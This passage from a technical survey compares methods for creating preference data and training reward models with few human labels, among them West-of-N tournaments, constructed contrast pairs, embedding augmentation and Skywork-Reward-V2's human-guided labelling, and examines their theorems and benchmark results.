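3. Run a tournament, with the teacher as referee, to find the best and worst responses. Mark the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.
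4. Optionally, filter the pairs. One filter keeps those in which the teacher is most confident that the best response beats the worst. Another keeps those whose two responses the policy was most likely to write, so that the data stay close to its usual output.
5. Train a pointwise student on an equal mix of human and synthetic pairs.

Comparing every pair among 64 responses would take 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 comparisons. The tournament begins with 32 random pairs. The 32 winners then enter a knockout, which takes 31 comparisons because each one eliminates a response. The 32 losers enter a reverse knockout, in which the worse response advances, and this takes another 31. The total is 32 + 31 + 31 = 94, less than 5% of 2,016. For any N that is a power of two, the total is 3N/2 − 2. The confidence filter usually needs one more comparison, between the overall winner and the overall loser, because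 the tournament compares them only if they are paired in the first round.

With the four Moon responses, the teacher might first compare A with C and B with D. If it judges well, A and D win. A then beats D and B beats C, so the synthetic pair is A over C, found in four comparisons instead of six. This method relies on consistent verdicts, because if they are circular, the outcome depends on which responses are compared first.

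In tests, West-of-N raised accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs by up to about 2.3 points, a gain similar to or greater than that from adding the same number of human-labelled pairs.

### Why the selected pair is usually right

Pace and colleagues support the method with a theorem. It applies when the teacher's estimate of the probability that one response is preferred to another is within e of the true probability, for every prompt and pair of responses. As N grows, the probability that the selected pair has the correct label then approaches a limit of at least 1 − 2e. With an error of at most 0.05, for instance, at least 90% of labels would be correct in the limit.

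The proof takes three steps. Let a and b be two responses that the policy can write and whose order is certain, so that P*(a beats b) = 1. The teacher's error is at most e, so:

P(a beats b) ≥ 1 − e

As N grows, the pool of samples becomes almost certain to contain both a and b. The selected pair is the one in the pool about which the teacher is most confident, so the teacher is at least as confident about it as about a and b:

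P(best beats worst) ≥ P(a beats b) ≥ 1 − e

Applying the error bound again, this time to the selected pair, gives the result:

P*(best beats worst) ≥ P(best beats worst) − e ≥ 1 − 2e

The theorem describes a limit, but the same reasoning shows why 64 samples might be enough. Suppose that 5% of the policy's responses are excellent and another 5% are so bad that anyone would prefer an excellent one. A pool of 64 contains at least one of each 93% of the time, compared with 3% for a pool of four.

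### Where the assumptions can fail

The error bound must hold for every pair, since nobody knows in advance which pair the tournament will select. If the teacher misorders even one pair that people would order unanimously, e exceeds 0.5 and the guaranteed accuracy falls below zero. The teacher for Reddit summaries agreed with 72.5% of held-out human labels. Noise in those labels explains part of the disagreement, but the teacher very probably misorders some such pairs.

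A small average error is a more realistic assumption, but it isn't enough, because selection favours the responses that the teacher overrates. How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed. It does little if, for example, the teacher's score is true quality plus an error, the two are independent and normally distributed, and the error has half the standard deviation of the quality. The top-scoring response of 64 would then score about 2.6 standard deviations of quality above average, of which 2.1 would be real quality and 0.5 error.

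Rare, large errors are worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one. Suppose the teacher greatly overrates one response in 500, perhaps because it contains an invented quotation. A pool of two includes such a response 0.4% of the time, but a pool of 64 includes one 12% of the time, and the teacher will then usually pick it as the best. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the best of N responses. If the reward model's error is small only on average, quality can decline once N passes a critical value. In the paper's experiments on school maths problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N increased.

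West-of-N has some protection against this, because the label is still correct if the overrated response is better than the one ranked last. If C, the vivid but mistaken explanation of the Moon's phases, ranked first and gibberish ranked last, the label would be correct, though C would be a poor example of a good answer. Pace and colleagues recognised that selecting from a large N could exploit the teacher's errors, but saw no decline up to N = 64.

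The theorem also needs a pair whose true order is certain. The proof sets the highest available value of P* to 1, although the theorem doesn't list this as an assumption. If the clearest pair that the policy can produce has a true probability of m, the guarantee becomes m − 2e. For some prompts, no pair is close to certain, such as when the policy answers an easy question correctly every time or when people disagree about what makes a poem good. If m were 0.8 for such a prompt, an error of 0.05 would give a guarantee of 70%, compared with 90% if m were 1.

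The confidence filter helps here. If the developer keeps a pair only when the teacher's probability is at least t, applying the error bound once gives P* ≥ t − e. This holds for any N, and no pair's order has to be known with certainty. With t = 0.95 and e = 0.05, every kept label would be at least 90% likely to be correct. The same reasoning applies to the 0.8 threshold in SSRM. The filter still relies on the error bound, so it also fails when the teacher is confidently wrong.

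Even correct labels can leave gaps, because a dataset of extremes contains few close comparisons. The Moon pair A over C gives no direct information about how A compares with D, which is also accurate. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, with a perfect labeller, a larger N widens the score differences the reward model has to learn. This makes them easier to learn from few pairs, but it also concentrates the data on fewer kinds of comparison. In a test with real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. In a simulation with far more pairs, the smaller N performed better.

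Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce. However, they underestimate the work this takes, because they state that a tournament finds the best of N responses in about log2 N comparisons. That is the number of rounds. A tournament of 64 responses has six rounds but needs 63 comparisons. A machine teacher can make these easily, but a person choosing the best response by hand would face far more work than the recommendation implies.

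### Self-training since West-of-N

Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for human labels further. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024, around the same time as West-of-N), one model starts from a small human-labelled set, then writes responses, judges them and trains on its own judgments over several rounds. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) starts without any preference pairs. The user supplies examples of good output, and the generative model's raw samples serve as the bad ones. The reward model trains on both, then scores more samples, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones are added to its training data, much as in West-of-N.

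In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) applied self-training to a judge model that explains its verdicts. They first trained it on a million labelled pairs, then ran three rounds with 500,000 unlabelled pairs each, labelling each pair by majority vote over several runs and discarding low-confidence verdicts. A second model, trained on 40,500 human-labelled examples with written reasons, generated an explanation for each label. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for an ordinary generative reward model trained on the same labelled pairs. The explanations probably account for part of that gain, so it doesn't isolate the effect of self-training, and the starting set of labelled pairs was not small.

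A judge can also train on its own verdicts without preference labels, but it may then learn to repeat its existing judgements. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to make this training more stable by using the judge's earlier verdicts. For each pair, the judge gives eight verdicts, each counted as +1 or −1. The method averages them, adds the average of the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds, and takes the sign of the total as the new pseudo-label. If five of the eight verdicts favour response A but three of four earlier pseudo-labels favoured B, the averages are 0.25 towards A and 0.5 towards B, so the new label is B. Verdicts that match the label receive a reward, plus a small bonus if their critiques resemble the judge's other critiques of the same pair.

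Self-training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy as a judge on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for training on existing labels. The self-trained judge did better because of a bonus for similar critiques, which the version trained on existing labels did not receive. Without the bonus, self-training reached 72.2%, so the pseudo-labels were nearly as useful as the real ones. Voting, like repeated judging, does not remove systematic errors.

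Labels are scarcest when a reward model has to learn one person's taste. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained such models on nine to 150 labelled pairs per user and a shared pool of unlabelled responses. The responses in the pool are unpaired, so the model must predict whether a user would like each one without comparing it to an alternative. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) had already labelled single responses according to whether their reward exceeded a threshold, but it used the same threshold for every user.

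A threshold requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which the pairwise logistic loss doesn't provide. A model that scores one pair 101 and 100 and another 1 and 0 has ranked both correctly, but no threshold separates the two chosen responses from the two rejected ones. Xu and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the square of each pair's average score, which pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. The penalty made almost no difference without pseudo-labels. But for users whose data the model had seen in training, self-training on pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it.

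Xu and colleagues also varied the source of the unlabelled responses, in an experiment with simulated users and a fifth of the labels deliberately flipped. Self-training added 3.2 points when the responses came from the same six language models as the labelled pairs, but only 0.7 when they came from two other models. This complicates the case for labelling the policy's own responses. The reward model most needs to score those responses well, but the teacher may be less reliable on them if they differ from the responses that people labelled.

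## The view that pairs should be written so that their order is known

Judges and self-trained reward models compare existing responses, and they make most of their mistakes when the two responses are close in quality or unlike their training data. A developer can avoid the comparison by deliberately creating the difference in quality. For example, a model could rewrite response A, the plain explanation of the Moon's phases, so that it wrongly attributes them to the Earth's shadow.

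The developer also controls how the two responses differ. Ordinary responses tend to differ in several ways, but those in a constructed pair can differ only in accuracy. If annotators rarely came across invented quotations, the developer can generate thousands of pairs that contain them. Even a weak model might write such pairs well, because writing a bad answer on request can be easier than spotting the worse of two similar answers.

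### Models and prompts of unequal quality

Two projects from 2023 introduced the idea. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) ranked responses by the model and prompt that produced them. Its system, ALMoST, relies on the rule of thumb that larger models write better responses than smaller ones, and that more or better worked examples in the prompt improve them further. For each of 10,000 machine-written questions, the researchers sampled five responses from LLaMA models of three sizes. The ranking ran from the 30-billion-parameter model with the best examples down to the 7-billion-parameter model with a single example.

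Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is often wrong for individual responses, because sampling is random. The part of the rule that favors more examples was weak even on average. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of a reference model, the 7B model won 12 of 160 comparisons with one example in its prompt and 15 with five. Better-written examples raised its wins to 52, more than the 39 that the 30B model won with ordinary examples.

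The researchers therefore filtered the pairs. One filter dropped responses with stock phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs whose chosen response was suspiciously short. The other used a judge, although the method was meant to work without one. It kept a pair only if a separate reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

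A reward model trained on the remaining 13,687 pairs ordered 65.2% of human-labelled helpfulness pairs correctly. Without the filter for length and stock phrases, accuracy dropped to 55.5%, below the 59.4% from always choosing the longer response. Training on 11,738 human-labelled pairs also gave 65.2%, and training on all 43,835 gave 71.8%.

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model with two prompts. For example, one prompt asks for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one, and the response to the first is labeled as chosen. The prompts are otherwise almost identical, so that the responses differ as little as possible in other ways. The researchers compared this with the usual procedure, in which the same model answers one prompt twice and then judges its own answers.

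With LLaMA-7B, constructed pairs produced a much better policy than judged pairs. Human raters compared the two policies on an eight-point scale, where the two scores in each comparison add up to nine. The policy trained on constructed pairs averaged 5.6 to the other's 3.4 for harmlessness, and 5.9 to 3.1 for helpfulness. The reward model trained on constructed pairs agreed with human harmlessness labels 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the one trained on judged pairs agreed only 35.6% of the time.

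Another experiment kept the constructed pairs but had the model relabel them as a judge. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons, so this small model was better at writing a contrast than at recognising one. The advantage mostly disappeared with LLaMA-30B, where the policy trained on the original labels won 53% to 55% of comparisons on the harmlessness prompts, 47% on the helpfulness prompts and only 36% on story outlines. Judges have improved greatly since LLaMA-30B, so avoiding their mistakes is a weaker reason for constructing pairs than it was in 2023, but constructing pairs still gives control over what the reward model learns from them.

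### Fixing the label first

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, made that control more precise. ALMoST and RLCD generate the two responses separately, but RMBoost writes the second with the first in view:

1. Sample an ordinary response to the prompt.
2. Decide whether the second response should be better or worse. This fixes the label.
3. Give the model the prompt, the first response, the label and definitions of several aspects of quality, such as relevance and completeness. Ask it to improve or damage the response on one or more of them.
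4. Label the pair as planned. A judge can then check the pairs, and the developer can drop those that fail.

If the first response to the Moon prompt were B, which is too technical for most readers, the label might be "better" and the aspect clarity for a child. The model would then write a response close to A.

Shen and colleagues explain the benefit as a trade between wrong labels and unusual responses. They give each synthetic example a weight, equal to its probability under the synthetic procedure divided by its probability in human-labelled data. If every weight were 1, training on the synthetic data would be equivalent to training on human data. A judge's mistake on an obvious pair gets an enormous weight, because people would almost never assign that label. For RMBoost, the weight simplifies to:

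weight = P(second response | prompt, first response, label, instructions) / P(second response | prompt)

This is close to 1 if the edited response is something the model might have written anyway. However, the simplification assumes the edit worked. If the model tries to damage a response but accidentally improves it, people would again almost never assign the planned label, and the weight is as large as for a judge's mistake.

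In the main experiment, Google's PaLM 2-L wrote the synthetic pairs, and Shen and colleagues trained several small reward models on human pairs, synthetic pairs or both. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on two human-labeled datasets, QA Feedback (answers to factual questions) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts).

| Test set and reward model | Human pairs only | RMBoost pairs only | Human + judge-labelled | Human + West-of-N | Human + RLCD | Human + RMBoost |
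|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA Feedback, Gemini Nano-1 | 63.7 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 60.9 | 64.1 | 68.0 |
| QA Feedback, Gemini Nano-2 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| QA Feedback, PaLM 2-XXS | 70.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 75.0 |
| TL;DR, Gemini Nano-1 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 75.0 | 76.6 | 77.3 |
| TL;DR, Gemini Nano-2 | 80.5 | 73.4 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| TL;DR, PaLM 2-XXS | 71.5 | 66.8 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 |

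RMBoost pairs gave lower accuracy than human pairs in every row when used alone. When added to human pairs, they raised accuracy in every row, by 0.8 to 4.7 points, while judge-labelled pairs lowered it in every row. Nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used only 256 pairs, and a difference of two or three points on so few pairs could be chance. The consistent direction across six rows is better evidence than any single figure.

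When the researchers replaced the definitions of quality with general words such as "good" and "bad", accuracy with Gemini Nano-1 on QA Feedback fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, the same as with human pairs alone. Skipping the judge's check lowered accuracy by only about half a point. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the pairs. In the same setting, adding pairs written by GPT-3.5 gave 63.3%, slightly below human pairs alone, while adding GPT-4's gave 66.0%.

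Another variant used a good response from existing training data as the chosen one and had the model write only a worse version. This raised accuracy on summaries from 77.3% to 79.3%, and it can turn a collection of good answers into preference pairs. RMBoost's main drawback in efficiency is that its prompts and responses are longer, using about 30% more tokens than RLCD.

### Good answers to the wrong question

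A model asked to write a bad answer may write an obviously bad one, from which a reward model learns little. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) instead asked the model for a good answer to a different question. They took 20,582 reasoning questions from records of real chats and had a language model answer each one normally. The model then altered the question slightly and answered the new version as well as it could. This answer became the rejected response to the original question. For the Moon prompt, the altered question might be why the Moon sometimes turns red. The answer could be accurate, fluent and suitable for a ten-year-old, but still fail to explain why the Moon changes shape.

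The researchers used these pairs to train a judge rather than a pointwise reward model. In each round, a language model judged every pair 15 times, writing out its reasoning each time. The researchers kept one judgment that matched the pair's known order and discarded the pair if none did. They then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on these judgments, and the trained model wrote the next round's.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds. The same procedure with about 10,000 human-labelled pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset gave 85.6% after one round and 87.0% after three. Accuracy with the synthetic pairs was lower after one round, at 83.9%, but improved more in later rounds. An ordinary reward model trained from the same Llama model on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%.

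RewardBench probably overstates how well the method works. The method's largest gain there was on the hard chat questions, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Many of those questions come from LLMBar, a benchmark whose builders produced many of the wrong answers in the same way, by answering a related question instead of the one asked. On tests with human labels for ordinary responses, agreement with people rose less, from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, and from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2's own validation pairs. Mixing synthetic and human training pairs in five proportions gave scores between 83.3% and 85.8% on RewardBench, at best barely above the 85.6% from human pairs alone.

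Wang and colleagues reached 83.8% accuracy after one round with the altered question, compared with 80.7% when they used the simpler approach of asking directly for a bad answer to the original question.

NVIDIA's team used a similar trick in *Nemotron-Cascade* for the synthetic part of its preference data. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each prompt to be slightly off topic, and a newer, stronger version of the model answered the rewritten prompt. That answer became the rejected response, and the older model's answer to the original prompt became the chosen one. This reverses ALMoST's rule, because a weak model's bad answers would have been too easy to recognise. The team also asked strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work. Its reward model experiments varied the underlying language model but not the mixture of pairs, so they don't show how much the constructed pairs contributed.

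### Pairs that contain no text

Writing responses takes most of the computing time in these methods. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) removes this step with LENS, which creates new pairs from the embeddings of responses. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a prompt and response together. The reward model is a small network that turns an embedding into a score, so it can train on an embedding that corresponds to no written text.

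LENS creates new embeddings with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an embedding into a probability distribution over 16 numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the embedding from a sample of that distribution. Training penalises reconstruction errors and pushes apart the compressed versions of chosen and rejected responses. To make a new pair, LENS compresses both responses from a human-labelled pair, adds a little random noise to each, keeps the most plausible results and decodes them. The new pair has the same human label as the original.

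Tao and colleagues prove that the order usually survives. Noise with standard deviation s in each of d dimensions has a typical length of s√d, and reconstruction moves the embedding by at most some error e. If a small change in an embedding causes only a small change in its score, then with high probability:

new margin ≥ original margin − c₁s√d − c₂e

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. The best setting in the experiments had a noise variance of 0.01, so s is 0.1 and the noise has a typical length of 0.4. The new pair keeps its order if the original margin is larger than the sum of the two subtracted terms, so close pairs can flip. The margins in the theorem come from the best reward model of this kind for the original data, not from people's judgments of the new embeddings. If an annotator mislabeled the original pair, every copy repeats the mistake.

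The researchers started with 1,000 preference pairs and expanded them to as many as eight times that number. Each reward model then picked the best of 16 responses, and a stronger reward model scored its picks. The table gives the average scores on the dataset from Bai and colleagues' assistant project. The scale has no fixed meaning, so the scores are informative only when compared with each other.

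| Method | Original pairs | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New written responses, whole model trained | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| New written responses, small network trained | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |

On Reddit summaries, LENS reached 1.48 with eight times the data, against 1.23 for the best method that used written responses. The third row shows that noise alone doesn't explain the gain. On one graphics processor, creating the data took 0.2 hours instead of 3.6, and the whole process took 0.4 hours instead of 5.2. In 61% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred a policy trained on responses selected by the LENS reward model over one trained on the text-based model's selections.

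LENS is sensitive to the amount of noise and separation. At fourfold augmentation, the score fell from 1.96 with the best noise variance to 1.63 with a tenth of that variance and 1.51 with a hundred times it. Pushing chosen and rejected responses too far apart also hurt performance, probably because the new pairs became too easy. People can't read the new pairs to check them, and the pairs are useful only with the language model that produced the embeddings.

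### Pairs cut from web pages

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, built preference pairs without human labels or model-written responses. They cut passages of web text in two and treated the first part of each as a prompt. The passage's true continuation is the chosen response, and the continuations of the other passages in the batch are the rejected ones. In a batch of 32 passages, each prompt has 31 rejected continuations, which gives 992 comparisons in total. They trained on these with the pairwise logistic loss, plus a penalty that keeps scores near zero. POLAR also needs no preference labels for its first stage, which trains a reward model to recognise which responses came from the same policy. Older datasets take the order of answers from votes on internet forums.

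Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text raised Llama-3.2-3B's average on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by 7.7 points. Accuracy rose by 16.1 points on maths and by 5.4 points on safety, which the training text didn't cover. The final average was only 36.2%, compared with about 25% for guessing. A model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 57.0%.

When the researchers cut the text only between sentences, the average gain was 0.8 points instead of 7.7. They attribute the difference to how the batches were formed. Cutting mid-sentence let them use neighbouring passages from the same document, so the wrong continuations were often on the right topic and harder to reject.

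Fan and colleagues also trained policies with the Qwen-based reward model. They compared it with an untrained version, whose scoring layer was still randomly initialised, and with two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which had been trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. The figures are percentages of maths problems solved.

| Policy and test | Before training | Untrained reward model | Web-text reward model | Better Skywork model |
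|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 26.8 | 39.9 | 42.0 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 78.9 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 42.3 | 42.8 | 43.7 | 46.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 88.4 |

The web-text model came close to the Skywork models and passed them once. But the untrained model produced most of the improvement in the first two rows, so these results provide little evidence about the value of the web pairs. Training on the pairs added 0.7 to 2.1 points.

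The pairs look more useful as preparation for ordinary preference data. Training Llama-3.2-3B on a mixture of existing preference datasets raised its RewardBench 2 average by 6.5 points, or by 10.4 if the web-text stage came first. Starting from Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama gave a larger gain, 13.1 points, so a developer who has such a model may have little need for the web-text stage.

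### Artefacts and unfamiliar responses

Critics of constructed pairs doubt that the order is known. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that a model may misunderstand its instructions, and that random sampling can produce a worse response from the better prompt. It therefore has the model score the finished responses as well. RMBoost's optional check serves the same purpose, and its small effect suggests that a capable model usually writes responses that match their labels. Filtering made a much larger difference in ALMoST, which used a weaker model.

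Even when the labels are correct, if one model or prompt produces all the chosen responses, the reward model can learn to recognise their typical features instead of the quality that the developer had in mind. Length is the most obvious example. In both RLCD and RMBoost data, the chosen response was usually longer than the rejected one, although RMBoost's length ratios were closer to those in human data. Developers can make such shortcuts harder to learn by matching the prompts, taking bad answers from the stronger model or changing only a few words. Larger reward models also seem less prone to them. In NVIDIA's tests of models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the smaller ones relied more on style and less on overall quality.

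Removing every shortcut makes the pairs harder to construct. The most useful rejected response is almost as good as the chosen one, so a small mistake by the writer can reverse their order. Yang and colleagues accepted easier pairs to get cleaner labels, and suggested making the two responses closer in quality once a judge was good enough to check them. Some later methods create variants only of pairs with a small margin.

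Constructed responses may also differ from anything the policy generates, and a reward model that has learned to detect planted errors can still score ordinary ones incorrectly. RMBoost reduces this problem by keeping one response in each pair as an ordinary sample, and when Shen and colleagues estimated the weights, RMBoost's were closer to 1 than RLCD's. RMBoost pairs used alone still gave lower accuracy than human pairs, as one would expect if some of the mismatch remained. LENS is designed to stay near real responses, so it can't add kinds of mistakes that the original pairs lack.

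The NVIDIA team found that during reinforcement learning, prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable and sometimes caused it to collapse, so the team took its prompts from the preference dataset itself. Familiar prompts don't guarantee familiar responses, however, because the policy keeps changing. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that RMBoost assumes its prompt writers know all the relevant criteria in advance, but a policy may develop faults that the writers' criteria don't cover.

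## The view that people must guide the machine labels

People who read a policy's responses can notice faults that no list of criteria anticipated, and they can look up a claim or run code before they choose. They can't do this for millions of pairs, so those who hold this view want machines to assign most labels and people to keep correcting the machines. A machine judge repeats its errors, so a single human label that exposes an error can lead to the correction of thousands of machine labels.

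The main evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public datasets and kept 26 million. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat every other open reward model tested on all seven benchmarks. It got 86.5% right on the hard portion of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can resist impressive style, while the best earlier model in the comparison got 62.8%.

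### Gold and silver labels

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Language models began by describing each pair, recording the type of task, whether the choice was a matter of fact or taste, how controversial it was and what a user would want from a good answer. They also wrote a short guideline for judging that pair. When people checked 500 of these descriptions, they agreed with the type of task 96% of the time and with the division into fact and taste 87% of the time.

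Annotators then used the description to choose the better response. For the Moon prompt, a guideline might be to check the astronomy first and then consider whether a ten-year-old could follow the answer. The rules required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run code. They could also consult chatbots on other questions, but had to make the final decision themselves. The developers call the results gold labels.

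Fewer than 20 people, including some of the paper's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 gold labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, well below the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues used for a human label, though the authors who helped were unpaid.

Language models assigned the far more numerous silver labels. Each round had four steps:

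1. Train a pointwise reward model on the silver labels, and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, search the unchecked pool for similar pairs, and take more of them where the reward model did badly.
3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as worked examples. Each model votes several times, and the developers then combine the models' verdicts.
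4. Add these labels to the silver set and any new human labels to the gold set.

The number of pairs retrieved in the second step depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the response people chose:

if p ≤ 0.5: retrieve 8 pairs

if p > 0.5: retrieve 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up

Suppose people preferred A, the plain Moon explanation, to C, the vivid but wrong one. If the reward model gives A a 0.4 chance of winning, it ranks them in the wrong order, and the search retrieves eight pairs. If it gives A a 0.9 chance, the search retrieves only one pair, because 8 × 0.1 is 0.8, which rounds up to 1. The number of pairs drops sharply just above 0.50, from eight at 0.50 to four at 0.51.

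The search compares prompts and descriptions, not responses. After a mistake on the Moon pair, it might therefore retrieve other pairs about astronomy for children, whether or not they contain a vivid falsehood. When a judge labels one of these pairs, the judge's prompt can include the Moon pair and the human verdict as an example of choosing accuracy over charm.

### Checking tens of millions of pairs

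In the second stage, the developers took the remaining public pairs, which already had labels of uncertain quality, and tested those labels with two reward models, without any labeling by hand. One was the best model from the first stage. The other, the gold reward model, was trained only on pairs that people had checked.

The developers sought a new label for a pair only if the best model disagreed with the existing one. The language models then judged the pair, again with human-labelled examples in the prompt. As a further check, the developers kept a pair only if the gold reward model agreed with its label and either the best model or the language models did too. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labelling.

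The developers also tried reversing the labels of pairs they had discarded. An experimental model trained with these extra pairs averaged 88.6% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8% without them. The developers didn't have the budget to examine the reversed pairs closely, and warn that some may be noisy.

To test the filter, they asked people to judge samples of its decisions.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
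|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold model together | 86% | 92% |

The gold reward model accounts for most of the improvement over the earlier model, which supports the idea that a fairly small human-checked set can be used to screen a much larger one. But people disputed 14% of the kept labels. If that rate holds for all 26 million pairs, people would reverse the labels on more than 3 million of them.

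### What the human labels contributed

The developers compared ways of curating data in the first round of the first stage, because repeating the whole process for each one would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the judges' prompts gave a score 0.9 points higher than judging without them, and used few extra resources.

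A second experiment, also limited to that round, varied what the annotators had to work with.

| Information and tools | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Descriptions of each pair as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people labelled a different set of pairs in each condition. Reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first two conditions are hard to tell apart. The gain from the full protocol is too large to be explained by differences between the sets.

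These results offer only weak support for human judgement on its own. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, not much more than automated judges did alone. The large gains came from people who used search engines and language models and followed guidelines that language models had written. The project's "human" annotation therefore relied heavily on machines, although a person made the final decision.

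The team also relabelled the gold pairs by several methods and measured agreement with the original labels. Judges alone agreed on 75% of the factual pairs and 63% of those that depended on taste. People without language models agreed on 81% and 76%, and judges with both human guidance and retrieved examples agreed on 93% and 84%. Annotators had used language models to produce the gold labels, which probably favours the methods that use them again. Even so, unaided people beat judges alone by 13 points on the taste pairs and by only 6 on the factual ones.

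In a longer comparison covering all eight rounds, the average score rose from 71.0 to 79.0 with human guidance, and to 74.2 when only a reward model and judges filtered the same pairs. With reversed pairs added, the scores were 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it. This is better evidence than the first-round results, although each figure seems to come from a single training run. The version without human guidance may also have had some indirect human help, because its filter appears to have used reward models from the main pipeline.

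It is unclear how far these results apply to newer judges. In the early rounds the judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the developers couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models on so many pairs. They later tested all their judges, including newer ones, as a single voting panel. The panel averaged 86.0% on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the 8B reward model's 85.8%. The panel did better on tests of correctness (89.6% against 83.4% on one of them), while the reward model was better at predicting the choices of people who use a public chat site (77.3% against 75.7%). Better judges may therefore reduce the need for human labels sooner on questions of fact than on questions of taste.

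On questions of taste, the protocol also constrains annotators most. They followed a guideline for each pair instead of stating their own preference, started with factual and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. This makes the labels consistent, but the developers acknowledge that it may leave out minority preferences.

### Training a judge on the labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* puts human labels in the judge's prompt. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called GenRM that uses human labels to train the judge itself. An untrained judge often reasons its way to a choice that people wouldn't make. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for two ocean animals. The untrained judge prefers an answer that names three because it is more detailed, while the trained judge prefers the answer that names two.

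The simplest version of GenRM trains a language model to name the better response without explaining its choice. The version that reasons learns in three steps:

1. The judge writes several critiques of the same pair, each ending in a verdict.
2. The preference label sorts the critiques into those with the right verdict and those with the wrong one.
3. Direct preference optimization trains the judge on the two kinds as chosen and rejected responses.

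People don't have to write example critiques, because the judge generates both the good and the bad ones. When trained only on its critiques with the right verdict, the judge got 67.4% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs right, about the same as before training. It got 73.9% when also trained on its critiques with the wrong verdict.

An ordinary pointwise reward model did equally well on those pairs, at 73% to 74%. Reasoning showed an advantage on pairs unlike the training data. On RewardBench, the judge that reasoned scored 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for the trained judge that didn't reason and 77.8% for the untrained judge.

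The contrast was greater after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic problems. On held-out pairs from that dataset, pointwise models got about 94% right and the reasoning judge 90.2%. But on the reasoning part of RewardBench, the pointwise model did worse than guessing, while the reasoning judge scored 87.2%, up from 76.6% before training. The judge's accuracy on the rest of RewardBench fell from 78.0% to 75.0%, so the training did not help it with chat and safety.

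Mahan and colleagues present GenRM as a way to align machine verdicts with human ones, but the labels in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. The general-chat results therefore show that a judge can learn another model's preferences and apply them to new kinds of response pairs. They don't test how well it learns from people, whose labels are noisier.

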